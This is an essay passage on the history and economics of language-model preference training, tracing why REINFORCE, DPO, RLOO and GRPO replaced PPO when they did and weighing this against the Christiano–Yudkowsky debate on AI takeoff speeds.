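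This is one participant's memory, and it makes his own paper look good. It also leaves out the earlier evidence against REINFORCE that the paper acknowledges. Ahmadian and colleagues list seven papers published between 2016 and 2022, three of them in 2022, as evidence that REINFORCE suffers from high variance and fails when there are as many possible actions as there are words. A researcher who read the literature in 2022 would have found published reasons to avoid REINFORCE, so the preference for PPO was more than habit. Ahmadian and colleagues reply that the earlier failures came from models with random or weak starting weights.

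REINFORCE also remained in use. When Rafailov and colleagues reviewed methods for training language models on preferences in 2023, they named it alongside PPO as a common choice. Inheritance from robotics also has little to do with the timing of DPO, whose inventors wanted to avoid reinforcement learning rather than find a better algorithm for it.

### Earlier attempts on weaker models

If REINFORCE works only because pretrained language models are good starting points, the simpler methods may have come late because they would not have worked earlier. Machine translation research can test this explanation, because translation researchers were training models with REINFORCE well before RLHF.

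In work presented in 2016, Ranzato and colleagues trained models to maximize BLEU and ROUGE directly. Starting REINFORCE from random weights did not work with a vocabulary of thousands of words, so they began with imitation and moved to REINFORCE gradually. The same year, Google described a translation system that it refined with a policy gradient. For each sentence, the system sampled 15 translations and used their mean reward as the baseline, which is close to what GRPO did eight years later. BLEU rose by about a point for English-to-French translation, but human raters saw no improvement. Bahdanau and colleagues, also in 2016, instead added a critic to get a less noisy signal for each word.

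*On the Weaknesses of Reinforcement Learning for Neural Machine Translation* (2019) offers a reason for the disappointing results. A trained translation model puts most of its probability on a few words at each position. REINFORCE learns only from the model's own samples, which mostly contain words that were already likely. If the best word has a probability of one in a thousand, it is sampled once in a thousand attempts on average. The paper concludes that training should be extremely inefficient. It also finds that training makes the most likely words even more likely, which makes others harder to discover.

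Five years later, Ahmadian and colleagues used the same fact to argue the opposite, that REINFORCE can do without PPO's protections. Both arguments can be right, because concentration reduces both noise and exploration. It helps when good responses are already among those the model is likely to write, and hurts when they are not. With a stronger base model, it helps on more tasks.

The pessimism about translation did not last. *Revisiting the Weaknesses of Reinforcement Learning for Neural Machine Translation* (2021) describes experiments in adapting a model trained on one collection of translations to a new collection of translated talks. The table gives BLEU scores on the talks.

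| Training | BLEU |
|---|---|
| None beyond the original model | 20.35 |
| Policy gradient, constant reward | 20.35 |
| Policy gradient, sampling temperature 1.2 | 21.58 |
| Policy gradient | 22.62 |
| Policy gradient, rescaled rewards | 23.50 |
| Policy gradient, sampling temperature 0.8 | 23.82 |
| Policy gradient, average reward as baseline | 24.53 |

The plain policy gradient gained 2.3 BLEU points, and subtracting an average reward raised the gain to 4.2. A run with a constant reward gained nothing, so the improvement came from the reward rather than from further training alone. Sampling at a lower temperature, which favors words the model already rates as likely, worked better than sampling at a higher one. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that too little exploration was the main obstacle. Noise seems to have mattered more here, and subtracting the average reward removed much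 of it. A critic-free method was therefore working on a translation model before InstructGPT, though BLEU is only a rough measure of quality and adapting a translation model is easier than training an assistant.

DPO's original experiments also show that it did not depend on the arrival of stronger models. In the film-review task, it outperformed PPO on GPT-2-large, a 2019 model the same size as the one Ziegler and colleagues trained with PPO that year.

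For reasoning, the quality of the base model clearly mattered. Plain reinforcement learning worked on DeepSeek-V3-Base after failing on DeepSeek's smaller models. A method that learns from correct answers needs a model that sometimes produces them. Weak models are thus a good explanation for why nothing like R1-Zero appeared in 2020. They don't explain well why nobody had replaced PPO in preference training, because OpenAI had GPT-3 from 2020 on.

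### Open models, data and judges

Until 2023, someone outside a large laboratory who wanted to improve on RLHF had few good models to train, little preference data and no cheap way to judge the results. All three arrived within a few months. Meta released the weights of its first LLaMA models to researchers in February 2023, and OpenAI released GPT-4 in March. Lambert dates what followed:

- Alpaca, which Stanford researchers fine-tuned from LLaMA on 52,000 examples written by an OpenAI model, came out on March 13.
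- Vicuna, another fine-tuned LLaMA, followed on March 30 and introduced the use of a strong language model as a judge.
- OpenAssistant, released on April 15, contained 161,443 messages and 461,292 quality ratings from more than 13,500 volunteers.
- StableVicuna, released on April 28, was the first open chat model trained with RLHF, using PPO.

Within seven weeks in 2023, four teams, apparently working independently, published simpler preference-training methods that avoided PPO: RRHF on April 11, RAFT on April 13, SLiC-HF on May 17 and DPO on May 29. The timing suggests that something the teams had in common had recently changed.

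Open models and data are the obvious candidate, and RRHF and RAFT did use LLaMA models. DPO fits less well. Most of what Rafailov and colleagues used was older:

| DPO experiment | Model | Source of preferences | Judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | GPT-2-large (2019) | sentiment classifier | the same classifier |
| Reddit summaries | GPT-J (2021) | OpenAI's comparisons (2020) | GPT-4 (2023) |
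| Dialogue | Pythia-2.8B (2023) | Anthropic's comparisons (2022) | GPT-4 (2023) |

A university group could have run the first experiment in 2019 and the second in 2021, with people instead of GPT-4 as the judge. Only the third used a model from 2023, and it could have used GPT-J instead.

Automatic judges made a practical difference because comparing several methods at several temperatures takes thousands of judgments, and human judgments are slow and expensive. Lee and colleagues estimate that preference labels from a language model cost less than a tenth as much as labels from people. Google could afford human raters and used them on the final candidates for *Gemma*, but it still tuned the training with automatic judges.

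SLiC-HF is the clearest exception to the idea that open models determined when the simpler methods appeared. It came from Google, which had its own models and did not need open ones. It also built on SLiC, a Google method from autumn 2022, before ChatGPT. SLiC already learned from ranked outputs, but it ranked them by similarity to a reference text instead of by human preference.

Another possible common cause is the attention that ChatGPT drew to RLHF, which would explain why Google's researchers developed simpler methods at the same time as the universities. New interest and new materials very likely both contributed, but ChatGPT came out only three months before LLaMA, so the dates of the four papers cannot separate the two effects.

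Open researchers used PPO only briefly before replacing it. StableVicuna, which was trained with PPO, came out a month before DPO. According to Lambert in *Lecture 6*, many groups were then struggling to reproduce RLHF in the open, and most models described as aligned had received only SFT. For these groups, DPO was more the first version of preference training they could get to work than a simplification of something they already had.

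Data mattered more to the adoption of simpler methods than to their invention. In December 2023, Lambert wrote in Interconnects' *Do we need RL for RLHF?* that open projects lacked data, tools and evaluations more than they lacked a good optimizer. He thought it was partly chance that the first models to break through, Zephyr and Tülu 2, had used DPO. Starling, an open model from the same weeks, supports his view. Its developers succeeded with an online reinforcement learning method, while their preliminary DPO run brought no significant improvement. They suspected that their starting model had already learned what offline training could teach it.

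None of this explains why the paper by Ahmadian and colleagues appeared as late as February 2024, since the models, comparisons and judge they used were all available by April 2023.

### Who had a reason to simplify

A laboratory with a working PPO pipeline had less to gain from replacing it. Removing the critic when training InstructGPT's largest model would have saved only about 3% of the memory, because the critic was far smaller than the policy. A team whose critic was as large as its policy would have saved nearly half. OpenAI also had people who understood PPO's many small details because they had written the code.

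The inventors' accounts mostly agree with this. Rafailov and colleagues, at Stanford, describe RLHF as complex and often unstable, and object to the computation needed to train several models and sample from one of them throughout training. According to Recall's *Stanford CS234 I Guest Lecture on DPO* (2024), an online summary of a lecture by three of them, they had struggled to get PPO to work on their own research problems. DeepSeek dropped the critic for similar reasons. Ahmadian told TalkRL that a simpler algorithm would be easier to move into Cohere's products.

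Laboratories also had a reason to keep some of the machinery. Lambert reported in Interconnects, based on many conversations, that the leading laboratories trained the reward model and the policy separately, which DPO makes impossible. Separate training lets one team improve the reward model while another works on the policy. A separate reward can also come from several sources, such as the result of running code. Lambert left open whether the separation was essential, but the later return to online training suggests that giving it up had a drawback.

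The publication record only partly fits this explanation. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic, which had the oldest pipelines, published DPO or a critic-free method for language models. But OpenAI had found best-of-64 selection better than PPO for WebGPT in 2021, and Google published SLiC-HF and used REINFORCE. Meta had a working PPO pipeline but dropped it for Llama 3. A working pipeline seems to weaken the motive to simplify without removing it. Publications are also a poor guide to what laboratories use, since a company gains little by announcing that it has found a cheaper way to train its product.

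### Faster text generation

RLOO and GRPO sample several responses to each prompt, and generating responses was for a long time the slowest part of online training. Software for serving language models to many users at once made it faster. One such program, vLLM, came out in June 2023 and soon became a common way to generate responses during training. In his 2024 lecture, Lambert noted that PPO was very slow without such tools.

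Faster generation with vLLM does not fully explain when the simpler methods appeared. Some of the dates fit, since DPO, which generates nothing during training, came a few weeks before vLLM, and RLOO and GRPO came eight months after it. But RAFT and STaR both sampled many responses before vLLM existed, and a team can sample more responses per prompt without generating more text by using fewer prompts. In the experiments of Ahmadian and colleagues, REINFORCE with one response per prompt did about as well as a policy gradient with a trained critic. It generated no more text than PPO, so slow generation cannot be the reason nobody published it earlier.

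Software affected which methods people found convenient. Hu (2024), who develops open software for RLHF, explains that PPO software has to make both generation and training fast within the same run, with four large models loaded. He considers this a major problem for models as large as Llama 3.1 405B. Iterative DPO separates the two phases, so a team can generate all the responses for a round with an ordinary serving program and then load the training program. By his account, iterative DPO typically needs three to ten rounds of 10,000 to 20,000 samples, while PPO updates its sampling policy 50 to 100 times.

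Fast generation mattered more once responses grew long. Without it, a run of R1-Zero's size would have been impractical whatever the algorithm.

### Verifiable rewards

Rewards from a checking program made it easier to see that reinforcement learning worked, because accuracy on held-out problems is harder to dispute than a judge's preference. But these rewards did not prompt most of the simpler methods. DPO and RLOO came from work on preference training. GRPO came from a mathematics project, but its main experiments used a trained reward model to score responses.

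Rejection-sampling fine-tuning for reasoning was the one method that started from checkable answers, and it came early. This is some evidence that researchers turn to simple methods quickly when the reward is easy to compute.

Verifiable rewards explain why GRPO spread in 2025, a year after its publication. R1 gave other teams a recipe with a simple reward, no critic and an impressive result. In early 2024 it was not obvious that such a recipe would work. Ahmadian, who had argued hardest for simplicity in preference training, told TalkRL that he expected treating a response as a single action to fall behind on mathematics and code, where a program could reward each equation or line. He thought that reasoning would need such intermediate rewards to generalize. R1-Zero later learned to reason from one reward for each complete response.

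### Before and after ChatGPT

DPO appeared 44 months after Ziegler's paper, and 38 of those months passed before ChatGPT's release. In that period, the few people with a working pipeline could handle its demands, and almost everyone else had no pipeline and no pressing reason to want one. Once many groups wanted one, several alternatives appeared within half a year. The evidence does not show how much of this came from new interest rather than new models and judges, but together they explain DPO's timing fairly well.

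They explain the timing of REINFORCE less well. Experiments and writing account for part of the ten months between April 2023 and February 2024, and DPO may explain some of the rest. Ahmadian and colleagues complain that those who wanted something simpler than PPO had removed reinforcement learning without asking whether a simpler form of it would work. In late 2023, as Zephyr and Tülu 2 drew attention, the public debate was between DPO and PPO, and researchers who disliked PPO could already use DPO instead.

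## What the simplifications were worth, and what they say about easy gains in a funded field

Dropping the critic cut the memory needed for a PPO run with equal-sized networks by almost half, and its time by perhaps a quarter. The resulting models were about as good as careful PPO would have made them. For a large laboratory in 2022, the saving applied to less than 2% of its training compute. Small groups gained much more, because many of them had never got PPO to work. The size of these gains is relevant to an older dispute about AI progress, over whether a well-funded field can leave large, easy improvements unused for years.

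### Compute and memory per run

With four networks of 7 billion parameters, PPO needs 252 GB, training without a critic 140 GB and DPO 126 GB. The saving in arithmetic is similar. Count one unit for passing a token forward through a network and three for training on it, since the backward pass costs about twice as much as the forward one. If every network has the same size and each batch serves for one update, the cost per token is:

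| Step | PPO | Without a critic | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generating the token | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Reward model | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Reference model | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Critic's prediction | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Training the policy | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Training the critic | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 10 | 6 | 4 |

Dropping the critic saves a smaller share of time than of compute. Besta, Schmidt and colleagues (2026), in *Performance Foundations of Parallel & Distributed Reasoning Language Models*, note that a critic doubles the compute of the training stage, but that generation takes most of the time because the policy writes tokens one at a time. They also describe ways to hide part of the time a critic adds, such as overlapping its updates with the policy's. In the S3AC experiments, a step with a critic took 27 to 40% longer than one without, so dropping the critic would save 21 to 29% of the time. Dropping it can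 also increase the total compute. In the terminal tasks of Wei and colleagues, a critic let PPO match GRPO's score with so many fewer responses that it used less than half the compute.

How much DPO saved in practice is harder to isolate. At an assumed price of \$2 per GPU-hour, Zephyr's run would cost about \$130 and the reinforcement learning of Stiennon and colleagues about \$15,000. Better hardware and software account for some of that difference. A university laboratory could have paid even \$15,000, so the price of computation alone did not keep most groups out.

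### Quality at equal budget

Early readers also saw DPO as an improvement in quality. *Direct Preference Optimization in One Minute* suggested that DPO might outperform PPO because DPO has no separate reward model that could underfit the preferences.

In later comparisons, the simpler methods did much better than PPO as most people ran it but only about as well as well-run PPO, so the results do not support a general gain in quality. Few of these experiments held compute equal, since most gave each method the same data or the same number of steps.

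Other changes made after pretraining have had much larger effects. *Takeoff speeds presentation at Anthropic*, a talk on how fast AI might advance, estimates that a single improvement in prompting, fine-tuning or scaffolding (the software around a model that lets it work in steps or use tools) often raises performance in some domain by more than a fivefold increase in training compute would, and sometimes by more than a twentyfold increase would. The original RLHF pipeline looks like an improvement of this kind, since labelers preferred a small InstructGPT to a GPT-3 more than a hundred times its size. That complicated pipeline brought most of the improvement, and the simpler methods that followed reduced the resources needed to get it. Eliminating all the compute used for InstructGPT's reinforcement learning would have saved only 1.6% of the total.

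### The number of groups able to do the work

No one seems to have counted the groups that adopted these methods, so the evidence has to come from the models they released. Open RLHF had barely begun when DPO appeared, and by the end of 2024 at least five organizations had released models trained with DPO or a variant. Many groups also adopted GRPO after R1.

The largest effect of the simpler methods was probably that more groups could do preference training, though open base models, public preference data and fast generation software, which became available in the same period, also contributed. A group that could not get PPO to work could do preference training with DPO, and that was worth far more to it than a 40% reduction in the cost of a run.

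### Post-training's share of training compute

A laboratory has little reason to search for savings in a stage that costs it almost nothing. Figures from OpenAI and DeepSeek show how small post-training was, and how fast it has grown since:

| Model | Post-training | Earlier training | Share of total |
|---|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT (March 2022) | 65 petaflop/s-days | 3,640 petaflop/s-days | 1.8% |
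| DeepSeek-V3 (December 2024) | 5,000 GPU-hours | 2.78 million GPU-hours | 0.2% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (January 2025) | 147,000 GPU-hours | 2.78 million GPU-hours | 5% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 (December 2025) | over 10% of the cost of pretraining | – | over 9% |

The rows are only roughly comparable. OpenAI counted arithmetic operations and DeepSeek counted GPU time, a measure that makes reinforcement learning look more compute-intensive because generating text uses GPUs inefficiently. The figures also leave out failed runs and experiments. R1 may have used little compute for a reasoning model, since Besta and colleagues say state-of-the-art training of such models takes millions of GPU-hours. They also cite OpenAI's statement that it increased reinforcement-learning compute by another factor of ten for o3.

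The incentive to remove the critic grew accordingly. InstructGPT's critic was much smaller than its largest policy, so it took under 3% of the reinforcement learning compute, or about 0.04% of the total, by the count of units above. On a \$100 million training run with the same proportions, dropping the critic would save roughly \$40,000, less than a researcher's salary. If reinforcement learning instead took a tenth of the same budget and the critic a quarter of that, dropping it would save \$2.5 million.

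Research effort followed funding, and the large comparisons of training recipes and critic models date from 2025 and 2026. But compute was not the only incentive. Meta dropped PPO when training Llama 3 because it wanted a more stable and scalable method.

### The efficient-market argument

If research works like an efficient market, then in a field where many people have money and reputation at stake, someone should already have made the large, easy improvements. The remaining ones should be small or difficult, so progress should come without sudden jumps.

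In *Takeoff speeds*, Paul Christiano (2018) applied this reasoning to the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with the broad abilities of a person. He also led the 2017 work that trained agents on human comparisons, so he helped create the pipeline that the simpler methods later replaced. He expected "takeoff", the period in which AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it, to be gradual enough that the world economy would double over four years before it first doubled within one year.

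His argument starts from the claim that before anyone can build an extremely capable AI, someone can build a slightly worse one. That system would already be worth an enormous amount, so investors would fund it as soon as it became possible. If a project could raise a given sum to train a system able to take over the world, then six months earlier another project should have profited by raising half as much for a system that merely transformed it. On this view, a single secret ingredient is unlikely to make the difference between a useless system and an overwhelming one.

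In the autumn of 2021, Christiano debated this at length online with Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, who had long argued that the change could be abrupt. Christiano relied on two regularities: valuable technology usually takes a lot of work, and the more valuable it is, the more people work on it. He thought the Wright brothers could succeed with so little competition because early aircraft earned almost nothing.

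Christiano accepted that funded fields can still have easy gains. He thought it was normal for a few people at Google to halve training time by thinking about architectures for a while, and he did not expect such gains to get much smaller by 2024. He also estimated that the language-model field of 2021 was a thousand to ten thousand times smaller than the semiconductor industry, and so not yet very competitive. A major AI application that came from a clever insight in a neglected area would have been serious evidence against his view. He still gave a fast takeoff a probability of about one in three, according to *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, Scott Alexander's summary of the debate.

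### Yudkowsky's objections

Yudkowsky replied that a small change in design can have a very large effect. A nuclear reaction dies out if each neutron produces 0.999 new ones but keeps growing if each produces 1.001. Chimpanzees have nearly the same brain design as humans but far less than a tenth of their effect on the world. A slightly worse version may therefore earn almost nothing, so investors have no reason to put much money into the area before the decisive step.

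Yudkowsky also doubted that money ensures a thorough search. He guessed that perhaps 300 programmers worldwide were working on machine translation, and that most were applying known techniques to another language or adding a small modification for a publication. He thought people could miss a better approach indefinitely. Christiano asked why the same neglect would not also slow progress toward transformative AI, so that it came in the usual small steps. Yudkowsky also thought that core research teams often stop benefiting from growth at about 50 people. Rob Bensinger, a colleague of Yudkowsky's, added that even a perfectly efficient market cannot account for facts that nobody has discovered.

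One of their examples resembles the story of the critic. Yudkowsky imagined an AI system that works only after someone tells its builders about a technique such as batch normalization, which rescales the signals inside a network to make it easier to train. Christiano agreed that this happens to individual projects all the time, but denied that it happens at the state of the art, where people have already tried the easy improvements.

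Yudkowsky at first suggested that EfficientZero, a 2021 program that learned to play Atari games from only 100,000 frames, might refute Christiano's view. By a later rough estimate, it needed about a quarter as many frames as its predecessor. Christiano guessed that earlier methods had improved by factors of two and four in successive years. He also pointed out that DeepMind, which had built the predecessor, apparently cared little about reducing the number of frames, and it soon published a similar method. Yudkowsky conceded the point, since a factor of four over two years was an ordinary pace for software. He added that even if progress sometimes jumps, it will look smooth in most weeks, so only a collection of cases can decide between the two views.

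This exchange took place before DPO existed, and applying it to post-training goes beyond what either man argued in it.

### Andrew Ng on DPO

A few weeks after the NeurIPS conference of December 2023, Andrew Ng, the founder of the online-education company DeepLearning.AI, wrote about DPO in a letter to readers titled *Outstanding Research Without Massive Compute*. He argued that if a university group could replace such a basic part of language-model training, the field was still new and much innovation lay ahead. He also took DPO as evidence that researchers could still achieve a lot with careful thought and modest computing resources. He thought the press would have announced a major breakthrough if a big AI company had published the same paper.

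Ng treats one easy discovery as a sign of more to come, which contradicts the efficient-market view, though he does not mention takeoff. Later results support him only in part. By Lambert's account, the many later variations on DPO's loss mattered far less than the choice of model and data. But in 2025, when the field had far more money than in 2023, using more precise arithmetic in a single layer still produced a large, easy gain in the ScaleRL study.

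### Four questions about the main cases

The dispute turns on whether researchers overlooked gains that were both large and easy to find.

| Question | DPO | Dropping the critic | Rejection-sampling fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Was the gain large? | Yes for groups without working PPO, otherwise a constant factor | Almost half the memory, perhaps a quarter of the time | Memory as low as SFT, with quality equal to GRPO's at best |
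| Was it cheap to find? | A few lines of algebra and models of up to 6 billion parameters | A changed setting, then an average in place of a network | Yes |
| Could someone have found it earlier? | Yes, by 2021 at the latest | Yes, by 2019 | Not by much, since it was in use for reasoning by early 2022 |
| Did those who would have profited overlook it? | For about six months after ChatGPT | Some of them, for years | No |

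The published cost of a discovery leaves out the failed attempts, so it understates what the field spent to find it. When Rafailov and colleagues wrote down the DPO loss, other teams were trying different replacements for PPO, and few of those are still in wide use. For the critic, though, we can estimate what a systematic search would have cost. Huang and colleagues list fourteen settings for PPO. Changing each one once, in runs as large as that of Stiennon and colleagues in 2020, would have cost about \$215,000 at \$2 per GPU-hour, which OpenAI could have afforded.

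However, such a search might not have shown much. The summaries were short, and carefully run PPO with $\lambda=0.95$ later did about as well on them as RLOO, so $\lambda=1$ would probably have looked like just another acceptable setting. Someone would still have had to notice that the critic is only a baseline at $\lambda=1$, and that an average could replace it.

The financial reward was also small at the time. Stiennon and colleagues used a critic as large as their policy, so they had as much to gain from dropping it as anyone. But if the simplification they overlooked had cut a quarter of the \$15,000 cost of their run, it would have saved them less than \$4,000.

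Of these simplifications, rejection-sampling fine-tuning best fits the efficient-market view that a well-funded field leaves few easy gains unused. WebGPT and Llama 2 show that researchers with plenty of resources were quick to try selecting the best responses, and used the method where it worked.

### Old mathematics that well-paid teams left unused

Removing the critic is the best example for Yudkowsky's side. Money and talent were available and the idea of doing without a critic had been public for decades, but habit and old warnings against REINFORCE seem to have discouraged people from checking whether it would work.

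This improvement required no new knowledge, only that someone question a standard choice. Bensinger's point about undiscovered facts therefore doesn't explain why the market missed it, which makes the case harder to reconcile with Christiano's view.

Besides using extra memory, that choice may have worsened results. In DeepSeek's comparison on mathematics, PPO with the usual $\lambda$ did considerably worse than GRPO. A laboratory that tried reinforcement learning on long solutions before 2024 could have seen poor results and blamed the whole idea instead of one setting. That would be close to Yudkowsky's description of a small fix that makes a useless method useful. But there is no published evidence that a laboratory gave up on reasoning for this reason.

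### Constant factors, found soon after the money arrived

Christiano's side can point to the size and timing of the gains. The savings within a run were mostly factors of two or less, which he had called normal in 2021, and they applied to a small share of the total cost. There was little money in the area before ChatGPT, and several teams published alternatives to PPO within six months of its release. No single group gets far ahead when several reach similar ideas almost at once.

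Adoption was also quick, and the inventors gained no lasting technical lead because they published everything. DPO led to sudden improvements in many small projects, but not in the best models. Christiano drew the same distinction in his answer about batch normalization.

The size and timing of the gains fit Christiano's view better. But RLOO and GRPO, which removed the critic, came ten months after the necessary models and data were available. That delay is evidence against a strong version of his argument, that funding alone guarantees someone has tried the easy things. The record is still consistent with a weaker version, that the gains people overlook in a funded field tend to be modest.

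Neither reading has much bearing on Yudkowsky's main concern, that there may be a threshold beyond which a small change has an enormous effect. Halving memory use cannot show whether such thresholds exist. The closest thing to one in post-training is that plain reinforcement learning worked on DeepSeek-V3-Base after failing on DeepSeek's smaller models. But that took a long training run and a far larger base model. Moonshot AI also reported a similar result for Kimi k1.5 in the same month, so even this advance did not give one developer a sole lead.
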